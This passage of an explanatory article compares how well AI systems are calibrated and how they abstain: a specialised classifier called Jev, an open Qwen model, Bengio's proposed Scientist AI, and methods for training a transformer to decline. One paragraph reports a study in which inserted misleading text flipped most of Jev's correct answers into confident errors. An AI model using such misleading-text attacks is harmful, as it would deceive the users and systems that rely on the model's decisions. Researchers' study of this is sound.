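Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains why a model that is well calibrated in one setting may not be in another. Two companies may receive different kinds of spam, but Jev gives the same message the same probability at both. Its 70% scores could therefore be right 70% of the time at one company and 50% at the other. This applies to any model that doesn't know the exact odds for each message, including an ordinary transformer. Rescaling the probabilities using labelled examples can help. With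 50 examples, Islam cut the typical calibration error from 9.2 to 5.9 points. Rescaling doesn't change which answer the model ranks first.

An attacker can also cause confident errors. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, researchers added text designed to mislead Jev without changing the right answer. The text reversed 61% of Jev's originally correct decisions, and in 73% of those reversals the wrong answer had a probability of at least 0.7.

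### Jev against an ordinary transformer

Deußer and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the same questions. They turned off its reasoning mode, gave each permitted answer a short code, and read the model's probability for each code. The table shows each model's accuracy on all questions and on the half where it was most confident.

| Test | Jev, all | Jev, confident half | Qwen, all | Qwen, confident half |
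|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (customer messages) | 79.7% | 96.3% | 77.4% | 94.5% |
| ANLI (whether a text supports a claim) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.8% | 98.1% | 81.7% | 97.6% |
| Belebele (reading in many languages) | 86.7% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.7% |

Jev was more accurate overall on three of the four tests, but the models' accuracy was within two points on the half of the answers each was most confident in. Some of this narrowing is inevitable because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Still, Qwen's ordinary probabilities were good enough to find a half with very few errors. Answering only that half would lose many right answers for both models. On Banking77's 3,076 messages, it would avoid about 570 of Jev's errors but lose about 970 of its right answers.

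The MMLU score may also overstate Jev's ability. Jev did better on questions that need calculation than on the others, even though it doesn't write out its working and the two open models in the study did worse on the calculation questions. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that Jev's training included MMLU questions.

Larger transformers were usually more accurate than Jev. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study of text labelling, which Tang and Zheng review, Jev trailed the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points, but its median cost was 44 times lower. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) ranked Jev first of 21 systems, but only because speed and cost make up half of the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher on accuracy and calibration.

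A developer can pass Jev's doubtful cases to one of these larger models. In one test on judging the quality of answers, Jev and GPT-6 together scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for GPT-6 alone, at 57% of the cost. However, Jev's confident errors are never passed on, and the larger model might not correct them anyway. In another study that Tang and Zheng describe, language models judging the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong repeated its mistake 96% of the time.

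Restricted answers don't require a specialised model either. In October 2026, OpenAI released the Decisions API, which returns them from its general model GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). It offers the same three types of question as Jev, according to Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026).

### Scaled Cognition's structural guarantees

Scaled Cognition, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, also promises reliability by design. Its model, APT1, is short for Agentic Pre-trained Transformer, so it is still some kind of transformer. According to the show notes for *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines* (Bronsdon, 2026), an interview with co-founder Dan Klein, APT1 treats actions and information as basic units instead of handling everything as tokens, which gives it "structural guarantees". The notes put the cost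 of building it at under $11 million.

The notes include no error rates and no description of what the guarantees cover. A guarantee about structure could ensure, for example, that an agent issues a refund only through an approved procedure, but not that the customer was entitled to the refund or that the agent described the policy correctly. Those claims need to be tested on real conversations, against an ordinary transformer with the same rules and access to company records.

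### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025. Their main aim was to build an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would have two parts: a world model that proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability of an answer is an average over theories:

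P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory gains weight if it makes the observed data likely, and simpler theories start with more weight.

Scientist AI's data includes what people write, but the system would not treat it as true. An ordinary language model trained on "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" becomes more likely to produce those words. Scientist AI would treat the writing of the sentence as an event to explain. The sentence might be true, or the writer might have been mistaken, as Walter Scott was when he attributed the novel to Percy in his review of the anonymous first edition.

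Suppose the system starts by giving Mary and Percy equal probability of being the author. It estimates that a reviewer would name Percy 80% of the time if he were the author and, because few readers had heard of Mary, 60% of the time even if she were. The review then raises Percy's probability only from 50% to 57%. If ten later articles simply copied the review, they would add no evidence, but a system that treated all eleven texts as independent would raise Percy's probability to 96%.

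A Scientist AI might be honest because it would aim to estimate what is true, not to imitate or please people. Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination applies to models that match the distribution of text, so it would not apply to a Scientist AI in the same way. Asked about an unknown birthday, the system could give each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and assert none of them.

The 2025 proposal is a research plan and reports no error rates from a working system. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The case for it therefore rests mainly on theory, which leaves several objections open:

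- Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and it could be overconfident like any other network.
- The system has to judge how reliable its sources are. If it trusts a group of writers who share a misconception, it will give the misconception a high probability.
- "This is true" and "a well-informed person would say this" agree on nearly everything people can check. Training might teach the network to estimate the second instead of the first.

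An ordinary transformer can also estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Kadavath and colleagues, whose work Islam cites, had language models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was correct. A Scientist AI would have to give better probabilities than a transformer trained on the same data to estimate them.

### Training an ordinary transformer to abstain

Developers can also teach an existing model to say "I don't know" without changing its architecture. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. Another method trains the model to state its confidence and rewards it with a proper scoring rule. *Bongard* (2026) notes that researchers had applied this method to text-generating models by 2025.

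This has an advantage over Jev for factual questions, because the model can answer in its own words without anyone having to list the candidates. It can also reason or search before deciding whether to decline. Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong but often declines, which shows that a general model can be this cautious, although Google hasn't disclosed how it achieved this.

A separate confidence score is easier to adjust than a trained tendency to decline. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model and score with different thresholds, whereas a model trained only to answer or decline has its level of caution built into its weights. Training a model to state a probability, or to follow a confidence level given in the prompt, removes much of that difference.

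A direct comparison would train three copies of one transformer on the same questions: one to decline in words, one with an uncertainty head, and one with an epinet. If all three answered the same share of questions, the copy with the fewest wrong answers would have the best method of abstaining. The questions should include facts that are often wrong in the training text, since all three copies could give wrong answers to those with high confidence.
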